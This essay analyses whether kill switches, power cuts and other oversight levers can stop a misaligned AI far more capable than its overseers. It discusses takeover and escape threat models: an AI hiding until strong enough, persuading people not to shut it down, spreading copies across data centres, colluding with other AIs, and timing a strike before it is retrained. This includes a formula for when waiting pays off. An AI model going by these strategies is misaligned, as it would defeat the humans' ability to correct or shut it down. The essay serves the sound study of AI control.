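# Can any means of human oversight survive an unbounded capability gap with a misaligned AI?

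## What the question asks and what it means for a lever to survive

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people keep the power to stop an AI system, limit what it does or correct it. At present that power rests on fairly ordinary measures, such as a company withdrawing a model or closing an account, a court ordering it to do so, or someone cutting the electricity to the computers. Researchers use the term "loss of control" for situations where such measures are no longer enough. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition from the research organisation RAND: situations "where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI". Much of the concern is about future systems that would be much more capable than the people in charge of them. The question is whether any means of oversight would still work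 against such a system if it had bad goals and there were no limit to how far ahead it could get.

In September 2026 two well-informed people gave what look like opposite answers within a few days of each other. The American debate about slowing AI down had turned to the "kill switch", an emergency mechanism for shutting a system off, and several bills to require one were before Congress. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, told CNN that a kill switch will not hold up in the long run, according to the paraphrase in The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). His reason, in the account of the same interview in ZN.ua's *Аварійний вимикач не спрацює, треба, щоб ШІ «любив нас більше за себе»*, a Ukrainian report, was that superintelligent systems could persuade people not to use it. Michael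 Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, thought a cutoff switch at a single site "probably technically trivial". "You literally unplug a cable," he told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*

Hinton and Vermeer may both be right, because they are talking about different gaps between the AI and its overseers. Hinton means systems that do not exist yet. In 2025 he doubted that AI could be kept submissive and said, "They're going to be much smarter than us" (Egan, *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI*). He does not think that point has come. A year later he told an audience that people might still manage to make AI benevolent "because we're still in control" (CNN, 2026). Vermeer was talking about the incidents so far and about local measures. He thinks doing the same worldwide would be "almost impossible". Neither remark settles what happens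 at gaps between today's and the ones Hinton fears, or whether the trouble Hinton expects would affect every means of oversight or only the switch.

### The basic terms

An oversight lever is any means by which people can stop, limit or correct an AI system. For example, Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, told the news agency AFP that whoever deployed an AI agent, a program that can act on its own, can stop it by denying it computing power (RTL Today, *Debate over potential dangers*, 2026). An independent safety audit is a less certain case. Hinton supports a proposal to make the leading companies let outside experts check their models, and such a check could well turn up a dangerous system. But the finding stops nothing until somebody with authority acts on it. If the law attaches a consequence to the finding, such as a ban on running the model,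 the audit and the ban together make a lever. Otherwise, the audit only gives information to people who hold other levers.

A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its overseers want and acts on those goals. The definition doesn't require malice from the AI or its builders. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes Hinton's warning that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". Subgoals are intermediate aims a system adopts on the way to the goal people gave it. A system that adopted and acted on such a subgoal would clearly be misaligned. The models that have caused alarm are harder to classify. Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI company SingularityNET, told CNN that models which had broken out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, were amoral, not evil, and did not know they were cheating. Their amorality does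 not rule out misalignment, but it is unclear whether they had a goal that conflicted with their overseers' wishes, or were carrying out the assigned task in a way nobody wanted and would have stopped when told to. Only a system that persists against its overseers' wishes tests whether a lever survives.

The capability gap is how far an AI exceeds its human overseers, equipped with their tools, at the tasks that decide whether a lever works. For example, if the lever is an official's power to order a shutdown, an AI has a full capability gap when it can out-argue the official and every adviser the official can call on, including other AI systems. Superiority in mathematics wouldn't help an AI stop a person from pulling out a cable, but it could be decisive against levers that rely on cryptography, which Vermeer lists among the existing tools for isolating a system. The gap can stay the same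 while AI improves, provided that the overseers' tools improve as quickly and remain trustworthy.

An unbounded gap has no upper limit, so the AI could exceed any given level of ability, but the gap is still finite at every moment. Physics, the limits of computation or the unpredictability of the world might impose a ceiling that no system's ability can pass. A ceiling would keep the gap bounded as long as the overseers did not themselves become less able. Writers on both sides tend to confuse a ceiling with diminishing returns, where each further gain in intelligence adds less practical power than the one before. Returns can diminish whether or not the gains ever stop.

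A lever is coarse if its final effect does not depend on anyone understanding the system. The standard example is cutting a data centre's electricity, which stops the servers regardless of the model's computations or goals. Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley suggested a less clear-cut case to Hall, a keep-alive signal for data-centre chips. Each chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. This lever is coarse in that nobody has to understand the model for it to work. But it also depends on the chip's makers having built a reliable way to tell genuine messages from false ones. A capable system might find a flaw in that mechanism, whereas unplugging a cable leaves much less room for flaws.

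A coarse lever can be small or large. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) sorts emergency measures into surgical and blunt ones, and its infrastructure examples are disconnecting a single chip and disconnecting an entire data centre. Both are coarse in the sense used here. They differ in collateral damage and in how much people must know beforehand, because disconnecting one chip is useful only if somebody knows which chip to disconnect.

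### The five steps of a lever

Using a lever takes more than a single act. Suppose a misaligned AI runs in one data centre, and people plan to stop it by cutting the power there. Five things have to happen: people have to notice the problem, decide to act, and carry out the order, the power cut has to stop the AI, and the AI has to stay stopped.

Overseers first have to notice a dangerous system and find out where it is. Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario in which a mid-sized firm's agent does harm for several weeks while the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong. They also point out that running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it did. A dangerous system could therefore run in more buildings than could have produced it, and those buildings can be smaller and less conspicuous.

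Someone then has to decide whether to shut the system down, and as Nitzberg says, "The problem is, there are people involved." The owner of the data centre may not want to. Vermeer thinks companies lack the incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown would lose them money and competitive position. Papernot expects computing power to become harder to use as a switch as more of daily life comes to run on AI, because all the legitimate functions would stop along with the dangerous one. If the owner refuses, the decision passes to a court or a government department. One 2026 bill, announced in Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), would give that authority to the Department of Homeland Security. Whoever decides may have to do so before the facts are known.

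Giving the order and carrying it out are separate tasks, often done by different people. Feldgoise and colleagues call the party with technical control over a given switch the "intervention owner", who need not be the AI's developer or owner. An official with full legal authority still has to learn who the intervention owner is and how to reach them. For a power cut, it may be the data centre's operator or the electricity utility. Colgan and colleagues allow for the possibility that the operator is unwilling or cannot be reached, or that the AI has compromised the operator's own systems.

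The effect itself is that the machines lose power and the computation stops. An order to the utility does not guarantee this. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection but kept running with on-site backup power. Once the backup is also off, the chips cannot compute, however intelligent the AI is. The case for coarse levers is stronger at this step than at the other four.

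Finally, the effect has to last. If the AI is already running in another building, or can start up in one, the blackout only buys time. Colgan and colleagues concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work against a system that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. People can also undo the effect themselves, for example by switching the power back on a week later because customers are complaining.

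These steps form a chain, and a little arithmetic brings out what follows. Write *p*₁ to *p*₅ for the probability that each step succeeds once the earlier steps have succeeded. The probability that the lever works is the product:

*S* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

If each step has a 90% chance of succeeding, the lever works about 59% of the time. Because the product can't exceed its smallest factor, a lever is at most as reliable as its weakest step. This also helps explain how Hinton and Vermeer can talk past each other. Unplugging a cable may be almost certain to have its effect against any opponent (*p*₄ close to 1), but persuasion acts on the decision to unplug it, and if *p*₂ is close to zero, the cable stays plugged in.

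### Survival curves and floors

Whether a lever "survives" a capability gap is therefore a matter of degree. A lever's survival curve plots the probability that it still works against the size of the gap. The curve presumably slopes downwards, and the dispute is about what happens to it at very large gaps. If it falls towards zero, a large enough gap will push the probability below any positive threshold. If it levels out above zero, the lever has a floor, a probability the curve never falls below however large the gap becomes.

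Because the probabilities of the steps multiply, a lever has a floor only if every one of its steps has one. The effect of cutting electricity very probably has a floor, but that doesn't give the whole lever one, because people must also notice, decide and carry out the order, and the system must not be running somewhere else. A lever with five equally reliable steps has a floor of 30% only if each step has a floor of about 79% against an opponent of any ability.

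A lever with a floor of 30% may still fail seven times in ten, so a floor does not guarantee safety. How much protection it gives depends on what counts as a single test. If people had to rely on the lever on ten separate occasions and needed it to work every time, their chance of success could be as low as six in a million. If they had ten independent attempts and needed only one to work, their chance would be at least 97%. Which case is closer to the truth depends on whether people can try again after a failure, and a misaligned AI would have every reason to stop them.

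A lever that is useless at enormous capability gaps could still be very valuable at intermediate ones. Colgan and colleagues expect the need for a power cut to be greatest in this middle range, when a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that people can identify. Gentler measures are enough against weaker systems.

### Three claims that people run together

"A superintelligent AI could not be stopped" can mean several things, and so can its denial. Three claims need separating.

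- Each lever fails at some gap. Pick any lever and any probability above zero, and there is a gap beyond which that lever's chance of working stays below the chosen probability.
- One gap defeats all levers at once. There is a single gap at which the chance that even one lever works is negligible.
- At least one lever has a floor. Some lever keeps a fixed chance of working, above zero, at every gap.

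The claim that each lever fails at some gap is equivalent to the claim that no lever has a floor, at least if survival curves never rise again after falling. For a fixed list of levers, it also follows that a single gap defeats them all, but people go wrong when they assume this follows without a fixed list. Suppose there are ten levers, and the last of them to drop below a 0.1% chance of working does so at some very large gap. At that gap all ten are below 0.1%, so the chance that any of them works is at most 1%.

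The inference fails if the list of levers can grow. Suppose people keep inventing levers as AI improves, each effective against a somewhat larger gap than the last. Every lever on this endless list fails at some gap, but there is no gap at which they all fail, just as every whole number has a larger one after it. Showing that any given lever can fail therefore doesn't show that there is a gap beyond which nothing works. People may or may not be able to invent levers at that pace against an opponent that is itself improving.

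*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports President Trump's assurance that we "always have something to stop them", which is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that one particular thing always works, which is the claim that a lever has a floor. It could also mean that something always works, though perhaps a new thing each time. The second reading denies only that one gap defeats all levers, so every particular lever could still eventually fail. Hinton's September remark was only about the kill switch. Concluding from it that nothing would work requires the further premise that his reason, persuasion, applies to the other levers too. It may, because most levers need a human decision somewhere.

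This is also why the number of levers is a poor guide to whether any will work. Ten levers that each have an independent 10% chance of working give a 65% chance that at least one does. But if the main way all ten can fail is that the same people miss the same warning signs, they will fail together, and the chance stays near 10%. Colgan and colleagues list four ways the milder responses to a rogue AI can fail. The developer may be unwilling to act or unable to, the AI may have compromised the system, or people may not agree in time that the situation calls for action. They warn against treating all four happening at once as bad luck, because an adversarial AI would try to bring that about.

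### An example from chess

The Elo rating system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, supplies a simple curve to practise on. It assigns every player a number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. The weaker side's expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players each expect 0.5. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker side by ten, so the expected score is about 9% at a gap of 400, 1% at 800 and 0.1% at 1,200.

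If an oversight lever had this survival curve, with the expected score read as its chance of working, it would have no floor. A floor is a fixed level above zero that the curve never goes under. The formula gives a chance above zero at every gap, but that chance falls below any such level once the gap is large enough. At a gap of 2,400 points, it is one in a million.

The table compares this lever with two others. One has the same curve with a head start of 400 points, which represents the advantage of people who own the building, hold the keys and have prepared in advance. The other has a floor, because it works 30% of the time whatever the gap.

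| Gap in rating points | Elo curve | Elo curve with a 400-point head start | Floor of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 91% | 30% |
| 200 | 24% | 76% | 30% |
| 400 | 9% | 50% | 30% |
| 800 | 1% | 9% | 30% |
| 1,200 | 0.1% | 1% | 30% |

The head start helps a great deal at first, but it only shifts the curve to the right. The reinforced lever performs as well at any given gap as the plain lever does at a gap 400 points smaller. If the gap is unbounded, this kind of preparation only delays failure, and past a gap of about 550 points the mediocre lever with the floor works better than the reinforced one.

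If the gap has a cap, the ranking of the levers can reverse. Suppose the gap can never exceed 400 points. The reinforced lever then never does worse than 50%, although it has no floor, and it beats the lever with a floor at every possible gap. In general, if a lever's curve only falls, its value at the cap is in practice as good as a floor at that height. A ceiling on intelligence could cap the gap, as could overseers' tools that keep pace or a decision to stop building more capable systems, which is part of what the calls to slow AI development in September 2026 were about. So a person can accept that every lever fails at some gap and still expect oversight to last, because they think the gap will never grow that large. The height of the cap matters as much as its existence, since a cap at 1,200 points would leave the reinforced lever with a chance of 1%.

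These numbers and curves illustrate how the claims differ and are not measurements of AI or forecasts. Elo's formula works in chess because players meet repeatedly under fixed rules, but there is no such record of contests between misaligned AIs and the people trying to switch them off. The existing experiments on how oversight declines as the gap widens use games and small tasks. A real lever might work almost perfectly up to some gap and then collapse, or it might lose most of its value early and very little after that.

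They also assume that the setting stays the same while the gap changes. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales quoted by RTL Today, considers an emergency shutdown "theoretically and practically possible" for a centralised system entirely under its operator's control, but much more difficult for systems with permission to act on other software and machines. The same lever could therefore be much more likely to work on one AI than on another of identical ability, depending on what their owners had connected them to.

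The horizontal axis is the most doubtful part of the picture, since capability may not lie on one scale. An AI might be far ahead of its overseers at writing software, slightly ahead at persuasion and well behind at anything that requires hands. Vermeer reminded Hall that many tasks require a physical presence. Each lever, and each step of a lever, would then have its own gap, and these gaps need not grow together. Anyone claiming that one gap defeats all levers would have to show that the AI is far enough ahead at every decisive task at the same time, which is much more than showing that it is far ahead at some.

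## The argument that a superior enough AI defeats every lever

The best-known case that no lever would hold comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in 2025. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to work on superintelligence, and Soares is its president. The view is older than their book. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined ways of restricting a superintelligent AI in a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argued that people can never fully control such a system. None of them sets out numbered premises, but their claims fit together into what can be called the argument from superiority:

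1. Motive: a misaligned AI has reason to resist any lever that would stop, limit or correct it.
2. Exposure: every lever has at least one step that the AI can attack.
3. Reach: a large enough capability gap lets the AI defeat that step.
4. Attainability: the gap can grow that large.
5. Timing: the AI gets that far ahead, and acts, before people use the lever.

Conclusion: a misaligned AI far enough above humans defeats every oversight lever.

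A lever works only if all five of its steps succeed, from noticing the problem to the effect lasting, so the AI has to defeat only one of them. The exposure premise is therefore easier to satisfy than it looks, because a lever is an exception only if the AI can attack none of its steps.

### The reasons for each premise

The argument assumes that a misaligned AI would have a motive to resist shutdown, because a system pursuing almost any goal does better if it keeps running. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, a capable, goal-directed AI would therefore treat a shutdown as one more obstacle, even without anything like a survival instinct.

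On exposure, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any channel through which an AI can do good is also a channel for harm. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, one of the book's online answers, they grant that burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete would make an AI safe, but say it would also make it useless. They then imagine an AI that may talk only to Alice, who is to build the new technology it designs. Alice will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand, which in effect lets the AI act in the world through her. They add that companies are not even attempting isolation, because an AI with access to the internet and people's email makes more money.

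The Alice example shows that a useful AI can influence somebody, but not that it can defeat every lever, since Alice may have no say over the electricity supply. The argument extends easily to levers that depend on a human decision, because the people deciding will probably consult those who work with the system. It is much harder to extend to a mechanical timer that cuts the power every night regardless of what anyone thinks.

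*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) tabulates Bostrom's four kinds of "capability control". Boxing isolates the AI, incentives make it depend on rewards that people hand out, stunting gives it inferior hardware or data, and tripwires shut it down automatically if it becomes too dangerous. Bostrom found weaknesses in all four. For example, an AI working for rewards may not trust people to deliver them, and even a minimal channel out of a box leaves some risk. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that such methods are "at best temporary safety measures". They would be temporary for different reasons, because a box or a tripwire may stop working once the gap is large enough, whereas stunting keeps the gap small for as long as everybody keeps doing it.

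To support the reach premise, MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people. They would do about two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI allows that experiments would slow them down, but still expects them to win a conflict for the same reason that a modern army would defeat an eleventh-century one. The comparison leaves out that an AI at first runs on hardware and electricity that people supply, which matters for oversight. A modern army would be in a weaker position if it had to buy all its fuel from its eleventh-century enemy.

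Yampolskiy's claim sounds similar to the reach premise but is weaker. He argues that AI can be made safer but never completely safe, and that where extinction is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". By that standard, a lever that worked 99% of the time against any opponent would be a failure. But it would also refute the argument from superiority, because no AI, however capable, could reliably defeat it. His paper is therefore better evidence that people shouldn't rely on levers than that every lever fails.

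The argument that such an AI can be built is that progress has no special reason to stop at the human level. MIRI's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to beating any human player within three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and giving an AI ten times the computing power sometimes only requires connecting ten times as many chips. AI systems may also speed up the research that improves them. These points make it likely that AI can pass human ability by a wide margin, but they don't show that the gap can be unbounded, since physical limits might still cap it.

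The capability gap also depends on the tools the overseers have. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that billions of competent AI agents could exist by the time a superintelligence emerges, and might oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents might collude. If so, the overseers would lose their best tools when they most needed them. How likely that is depends on how well alignment works for the weaker systems, which is a separate dispute.

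On timing, the index of online answers to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a one-line reply to people who propose pulling the plug: "A smart AI escapes before you know there's an issue." This premise is the most contested, and much of the disagreement about the others eventually becomes disagreement about this one.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

People who doubt the reach premise often ask how an AI would defeat a power cut. Defenders of the premise answer that they don't need to know. A person playing Stockfish, the leading chess program, can predict that they will lose even though they can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish does. MIRI quotes Stuart Russell, whose AI textbook is the most widely used, describing the world as "a larger chess board" on which machines may one day make better moves than people. MIRI thinks the weaker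 side would be even worse off in the real world than in chess, because the real world offers so many more kinds of move.

The chess analogy is a good answer to the objection that nobody can say how an AI would get past a particular lever, since failing to think of a way doesn't show that there isn't one. But people are confident that Stockfish will win because it has played an enormous number of games under the same rules, and there is no comparable record of contests over levers. Without one, the prediction that a superior AI would win depends on how closely resisting a shutdown resembles winning at chess.

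The outcome of a chess game also depends on the position as well as on skill. A beginner who sees a checkmate in one move beats Stockfish, and would beat any stronger engine. A person standing next to the only computer that runs an AI, with a hand on the cable, may be in a similar position. Defenders of the argument would say that a strong player never lets such a position arise. That is usually true in chess, where the two sides start equal, but the people who build an AI choose the starting position and make the first several moves. Whether they waste that advantage depends on their timing.

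The online essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* uses odds to make this argument. It imagines a team game with ratings up to about 14,000, in which an average player has about 2,000 and every further 1,500 points triple the odds of winning. The best player is eight of these steps above the average one, so the odds are 3⁸, or 6,561 to 1, in the best player's favor. As with the Elo formula in chess, the weaker side's chance keeps falling toward zero as the gap grows. The essay considers even these odds too generous to the weaker side, because experts stop making mistakes that anyone can exploit. It argues that an AI could win without extraordinary powers, by being a little more reliable than people at nearly everything.

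The essay's confidence comes partly from defining intelligence as the ability to choose what happens in spite of active opposition. An AI more intelligent than humanity then gets its way by definition, and as the essay puts it, "there are no extra argument steps necessary". This makes the reach premise trivially true and leaves all the difficulty with attainability, because it is an open question whether anybody could build such an AI. If intelligence instead means solving problems quickly and well, the difficulty lies with reach. AI already exceeds people at many such problems, but whether this lets it defeat a lever would have to be investigated. The argument has to keep to one meaning throughout. Using the first meaning for reach and the second for attainability would make both premises look secure, when neither definition secures both.

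### The conquistadors

If defeating a lever required a gigantic capability gap, it would be hard to show that an AI could attain one. In a 2020 essay for the research project AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a modest advantage can be enough, drawing mainly on the conquests of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and two years later he had conquered an empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually commanding about a thousand Europeans, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513.

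Kokotajlo thinks these forces had better technology than their opponents, but not by much. Steel armour and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but armoured soldiers still died, and some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo guesses that the invaders made up the difference with strategic and diplomatic cunning learned from earlier conquests. He infers that an AI wouldn't need godlike technology or the ability to persuade anyone of anything. An advantage about as large as Cortés had over his opponents might be enough. He notes that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

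Cortés had a lot of help. By Kokotajlo's figures, he commanded about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors at the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, so Spaniards made up about 1% of his force. Smallpox was killing people throughout the region by then. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, a passage from a history textbook, gives the epidemic as much weight in the city's fall as military resources and strategy. Pizarro arrived during a civil war that followed the Inca emperor's death in an epidemic.

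Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had made much progress, and that neither plague nor civil war explains Afonso's victories. Both points are fair, but Afonso sought ports rather than whole empires, and he had more support from home. The Spaniards also lost some fights despite their advantage, as when Manco Inca, a puppet ruler who rebelled, wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. The cases are good evidence that a small force can win when its opponents are divided or in disarray, but much weaker evidence that a small lead in technology and planning is enough on its own.

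The alliances may be the part of the story most relevant to oversight. Kokotajlo suggests picturing a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge. An AI with human allies could interfere with both the decision to use a lever and the execution of the order, without any new weapon. The analogy is less informative about a lever's physical effect, because nobody in Mexico had a switch that could stop the Spaniards. The Aztecs' closest equivalent was their overwhelming numbers while Cortés still had few allies, but the emperor received him in the capital instead of using them.

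### Whether each lever failing means that all fail together

The argument's premises concern one lever at a time, but its conclusion covers all of them. For a fixed list of levers, the conclusion still follows whether or not their failures are connected, but the attainability and timing premises must then be true of even the most robust lever. If an AI can get past four levers out of five, people will still stop it with the fifth if they use it in time, so showing that it could talk its way past a gatekeeper doesn't show that every lever would fail. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky warned against the sweeping claim that nobody could ever build a friendly AI, writing that "it only takes a single counterexample to falsify a universal quantifier." The same warning applies to the claim that no lever could work.

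At less extreme gaps, where every lever still has a reasonable chance, a great deal depends on whether the levers fail for the same reasons. Suppose people have five levers, each of which fails 20% of the time against a particular AI, and any one of which would stop it. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about 0.03%. Now suppose that the levers share a weakness, such as relying on the same monitoring software to raise the alarm, and that the AI has a 10% chance of finding it. All five then fail together at least 10% of the time, which is more than 300 times as often.

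Testing the levers one by one might never reveal the shared weakness, because each lever could still fail exactly 20% of the time, with half of its failures coming from that weakness and half from its own faults. Adding more levers with the same weakness wouldn't help much, since the chance that all of them fail would stay at 10% or more. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI safety methods, comparing seven of them against seven failure modes to see how much their failures overlap. If all the methods failed under the same conditions, using several would give no more protection than using one.

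The 10% was fixed in this example, but against an AI that is looking for weaknesses it would presumably rise with the capability gap. This is the most plausible route from "each lever fails" to "all fail together". The AI doesn't have to be overwhelmingly better at everything, as long as the levers depend on something it is good at attacking. Human judgement is the obvious candidate, since most levers require a person to notice something and make a decision.

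MIRI applies the same arithmetic to the AI's attempts to take over. A superintelligence could try many ways at once, and "only one of them needs to work". With five independent attempts, each 20% likely to succeed, it would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. Levers that each fail 20% of the time can therefore make safety nearly certain or disaster probable, depending on how they are arranged. An AI that any one of five levers can stop has to defeat all five, but if copies of it are running in five buildings with one switch each, a single failed switch leaves a copy running. Defenders of levers usually picture the first arrangement and their opponents the second, which an AI that could spread would have reason to bring about.

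### Assuming more intelligence each time

Critics complain that the argument can't be refuted. Its defenders can reply to any proposed lever that a smarter AI would get around it, and if that isn't convincing, they can make the AI smarter still. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a related charge against Yudkowsky and Soares. It says that the title of their book leads one to expect plenty of evidence that building superintelligence would kill everyone, and that the book is not full of such evidence. One commenter replied that the paper insisted on empirical evidence alone, and that Yudkowsky had anticipated this demand years before.

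The commenter has a point. Nobody can directly observe a superintelligence before one exists, and people accept other predictions without direct observation, such as that an asteroid of a given size would cause a mass extinction. But they accept those predictions because the physics behind them has passed many tests elsewhere, and no theory of contests between minds of very different ability has a comparable record.

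Defenders of the reach premise may also assume a more intelligent AI, because the question is about a gap without limit. The reply to critics should be that each larger gap makes the claims about attainability and timing harder to defend. If a lever would take twice the gap to defeat, the AI has to attain twice the gap before anyone uses the lever. The argument becomes illegitimate if it assumes an AI clever enough to defeat the lever, but estimates how soon this could happen from a less capable one, such as next year's model.

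Defenders of this argument can make it testable by stating in advance what an AI would have to be able to do to defeat a given lever, and the minimum probability that such an AI would succeed. Optimists about oversight should be equally precise, because their claim can't be tested either if they respond to every failed lever by promising a better one.

### Whether the AI can wait

The timing premise depends on concealment. MIRI thinks that even fairly unintelligent people can "lay low and act nice until you have an opportunity to seize power". In its account, a superintelligent adversary makes itself undetectable or indispensable until it can strike decisively. The first two steps in using a lever are noticing a problem and deciding on a shutdown. An undetectable AI prevents the first, and an indispensable one prevents the second because people depend on it too much to shut it down.

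Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into "before" and "after" on this basis. Before, the AI can't kill everyone or stop people from changing its goals. After, it would succeed at both if it tried. Engineers can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work on the first try in the second. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, by a reader with a background in social science and national security, calls this division the assumption on which the book's whole argument depends. The reviewer asks why there should be no period in between, when an AI might win or lose a fight with humanity. Sides with vast advantages sometimes lose wars, and brilliant schemes sometimes fail.

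The middle period could disappear if the AI improves itself fast enough to pass through it almost instantly, or if it is clever enough to wait. The reviewer doubts it would be that clever, because an AI that only might win is near human intelligence, and humans often start wars too early. Waiting can also be dangerous for the AI. If its developers are about to retrain it and it wants to keep its present goals, it may have to act while its chances are still poor.

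A simple calculation brings out what this disagreement depends on. Let *p* be the AI's chance of success if it acts now, *q* its chance if it waits until it is stronger, and *r* the risk that people retrain, replace or shut it down in the meantime. If success is all it cares about, waiting is better when

(1 − *r*) × *q* > *p*

If its chance of success is 20% now and 95% later, the AI should wait unless the risk of losing its opportunity, *r*, is above 79%. If its chance now is 60%, it should act if *r* is above about 37%. AI companies replace their models often, which raises *r* and favours the gradualists, who expect weaker systems to fail first and visibly. But an AI that expects its successors to share its goals loses little by being replaced, so it can wait several generations.

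In the discussion under the review, commenters who side with the book argue that the comparison with hasty generals is misleading, because people contemplating a war can rarely count on becoming relatively stronger by waiting, whereas an AI in a rapidly advancing field may be able to. Another commenter answers that more capable AIs are also on the way, that nobody will have aligned them with the earlier AI's goals, and that they threaten it at least as much as they threaten people. The case for waiting also depends on the AI judging its own chances correctly, and among many systems of roughly human ability, it would be surprising if none misjudged theirs. If twenty systems each had an independent 10% chance of making a premature attempt, the chance of at least one attempt would be 88%.

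A visible failure helps only if people respond to it, and the argument's defenders also give reasons to doubt that they would. MIRI observes that the first AIs to try something dangerous, such as deceiving their testers, are bad at it, which leads some observers to conclude that the behaviour is harmless. Training against the visible signs may then teach later systems to hide them. Even a warning that everyone believes may not lead to a shutdown if the economy depends on the system by then. Yudkowsky and Soares say that "humanity isn't great at responding to shocks", which Kraus calls a sweeping statement that would take a book of its own to assess.

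Kraus thinks their scenario reaches its conclusion too easily. It features an AI called Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, the world has no meaningful regulation of AI, and nobody suspects a machine when a terrible plague breaks out. Kraus finds this implausible in a world with AI that advanced. The kill-switch bills before Congress lend him some support, since one of them responded directly to a security incident involving OpenAI's systems, so people did not simply explain that warning away. But introducing a bill falls far short of creating a lever that works, and even further short of halting development.

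Some defenders accept that warnings may well come but say that a superior enough AI would still defeat every lever. In their view, people who defeat a moderately dangerous AI will then face a stronger one, and the methods that worked the first time may not work again. One commenter under the review argued that the prospect of warnings is a reason to doubt that anyone will build an overwhelming superintelligence, but not a reason to think people would survive one. This distinction is sensible, and it considerably narrows the timing premise to an AI that is already far ahead when it first turns against its overseers. Kraus doubts that there will be a sharp break between systems weak enough to study and systems too strong to stop, and nobody has shown that there must be.

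Concealment also works only against levers that people pull after noticing a problem. The keep-alive signal described earlier doesn't depend on anyone noticing, because the chip stops unless the authorities renew its permission every minute. A hidden AI would still have to keep the renewals coming, but it could do so by being useful and causing no trouble.

### What the undecidability proofs cover

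Alfonseca and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that seems to show directly that a superior enough AI defeats every lever. They count a superintelligent machine as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure that can always correctly determine, for any program and any input, whether running the program on that input will harm humans. They prove that no such procedure exists.

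1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then, if *T* ever finishes, does something harmful.
2. The new program harms people if and only if *T* finishes.
3. A checker that always judged such programs correctly would therefore reveal, for every *T* and *I*, whether *T* finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs and inputs. So the checker can't exist.

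A question is undecidable if no procedure answers it correctly in every case. To apply undecidability to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Containing it would then require answering an undecidable question for every possible program.

The proof is correct, but very little follows from it about any particular system. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (CSER), compares it to the fact that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, although Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. Developers could also build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, whereas the proof assumes one that does. CSER adds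 that real systems may still be very hard to predict simply because they are complex. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that the result does not make every program unpredictable, and that in practice the error rate could, in the best case, be made arbitrarily small but never zero.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that if a system always stops after a fixed number of steps and its input has a fixed length of *L* bits, somebody could in principle check all 2^*L* possible inputs. In practice there are far too many to check, since even 300 bits, enough for about 38 letters of text, give more possibilities than there are atoms in the observable universe. Their more practical suggestion is a filter that replaces any output a "judge" program rejects with a harmless one. This works only if somebody can write the judge, which they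 admit is the main difficulty. Running the system in a loop, as AI agents do, removes the guarantee unless a counter forces the loop to end.

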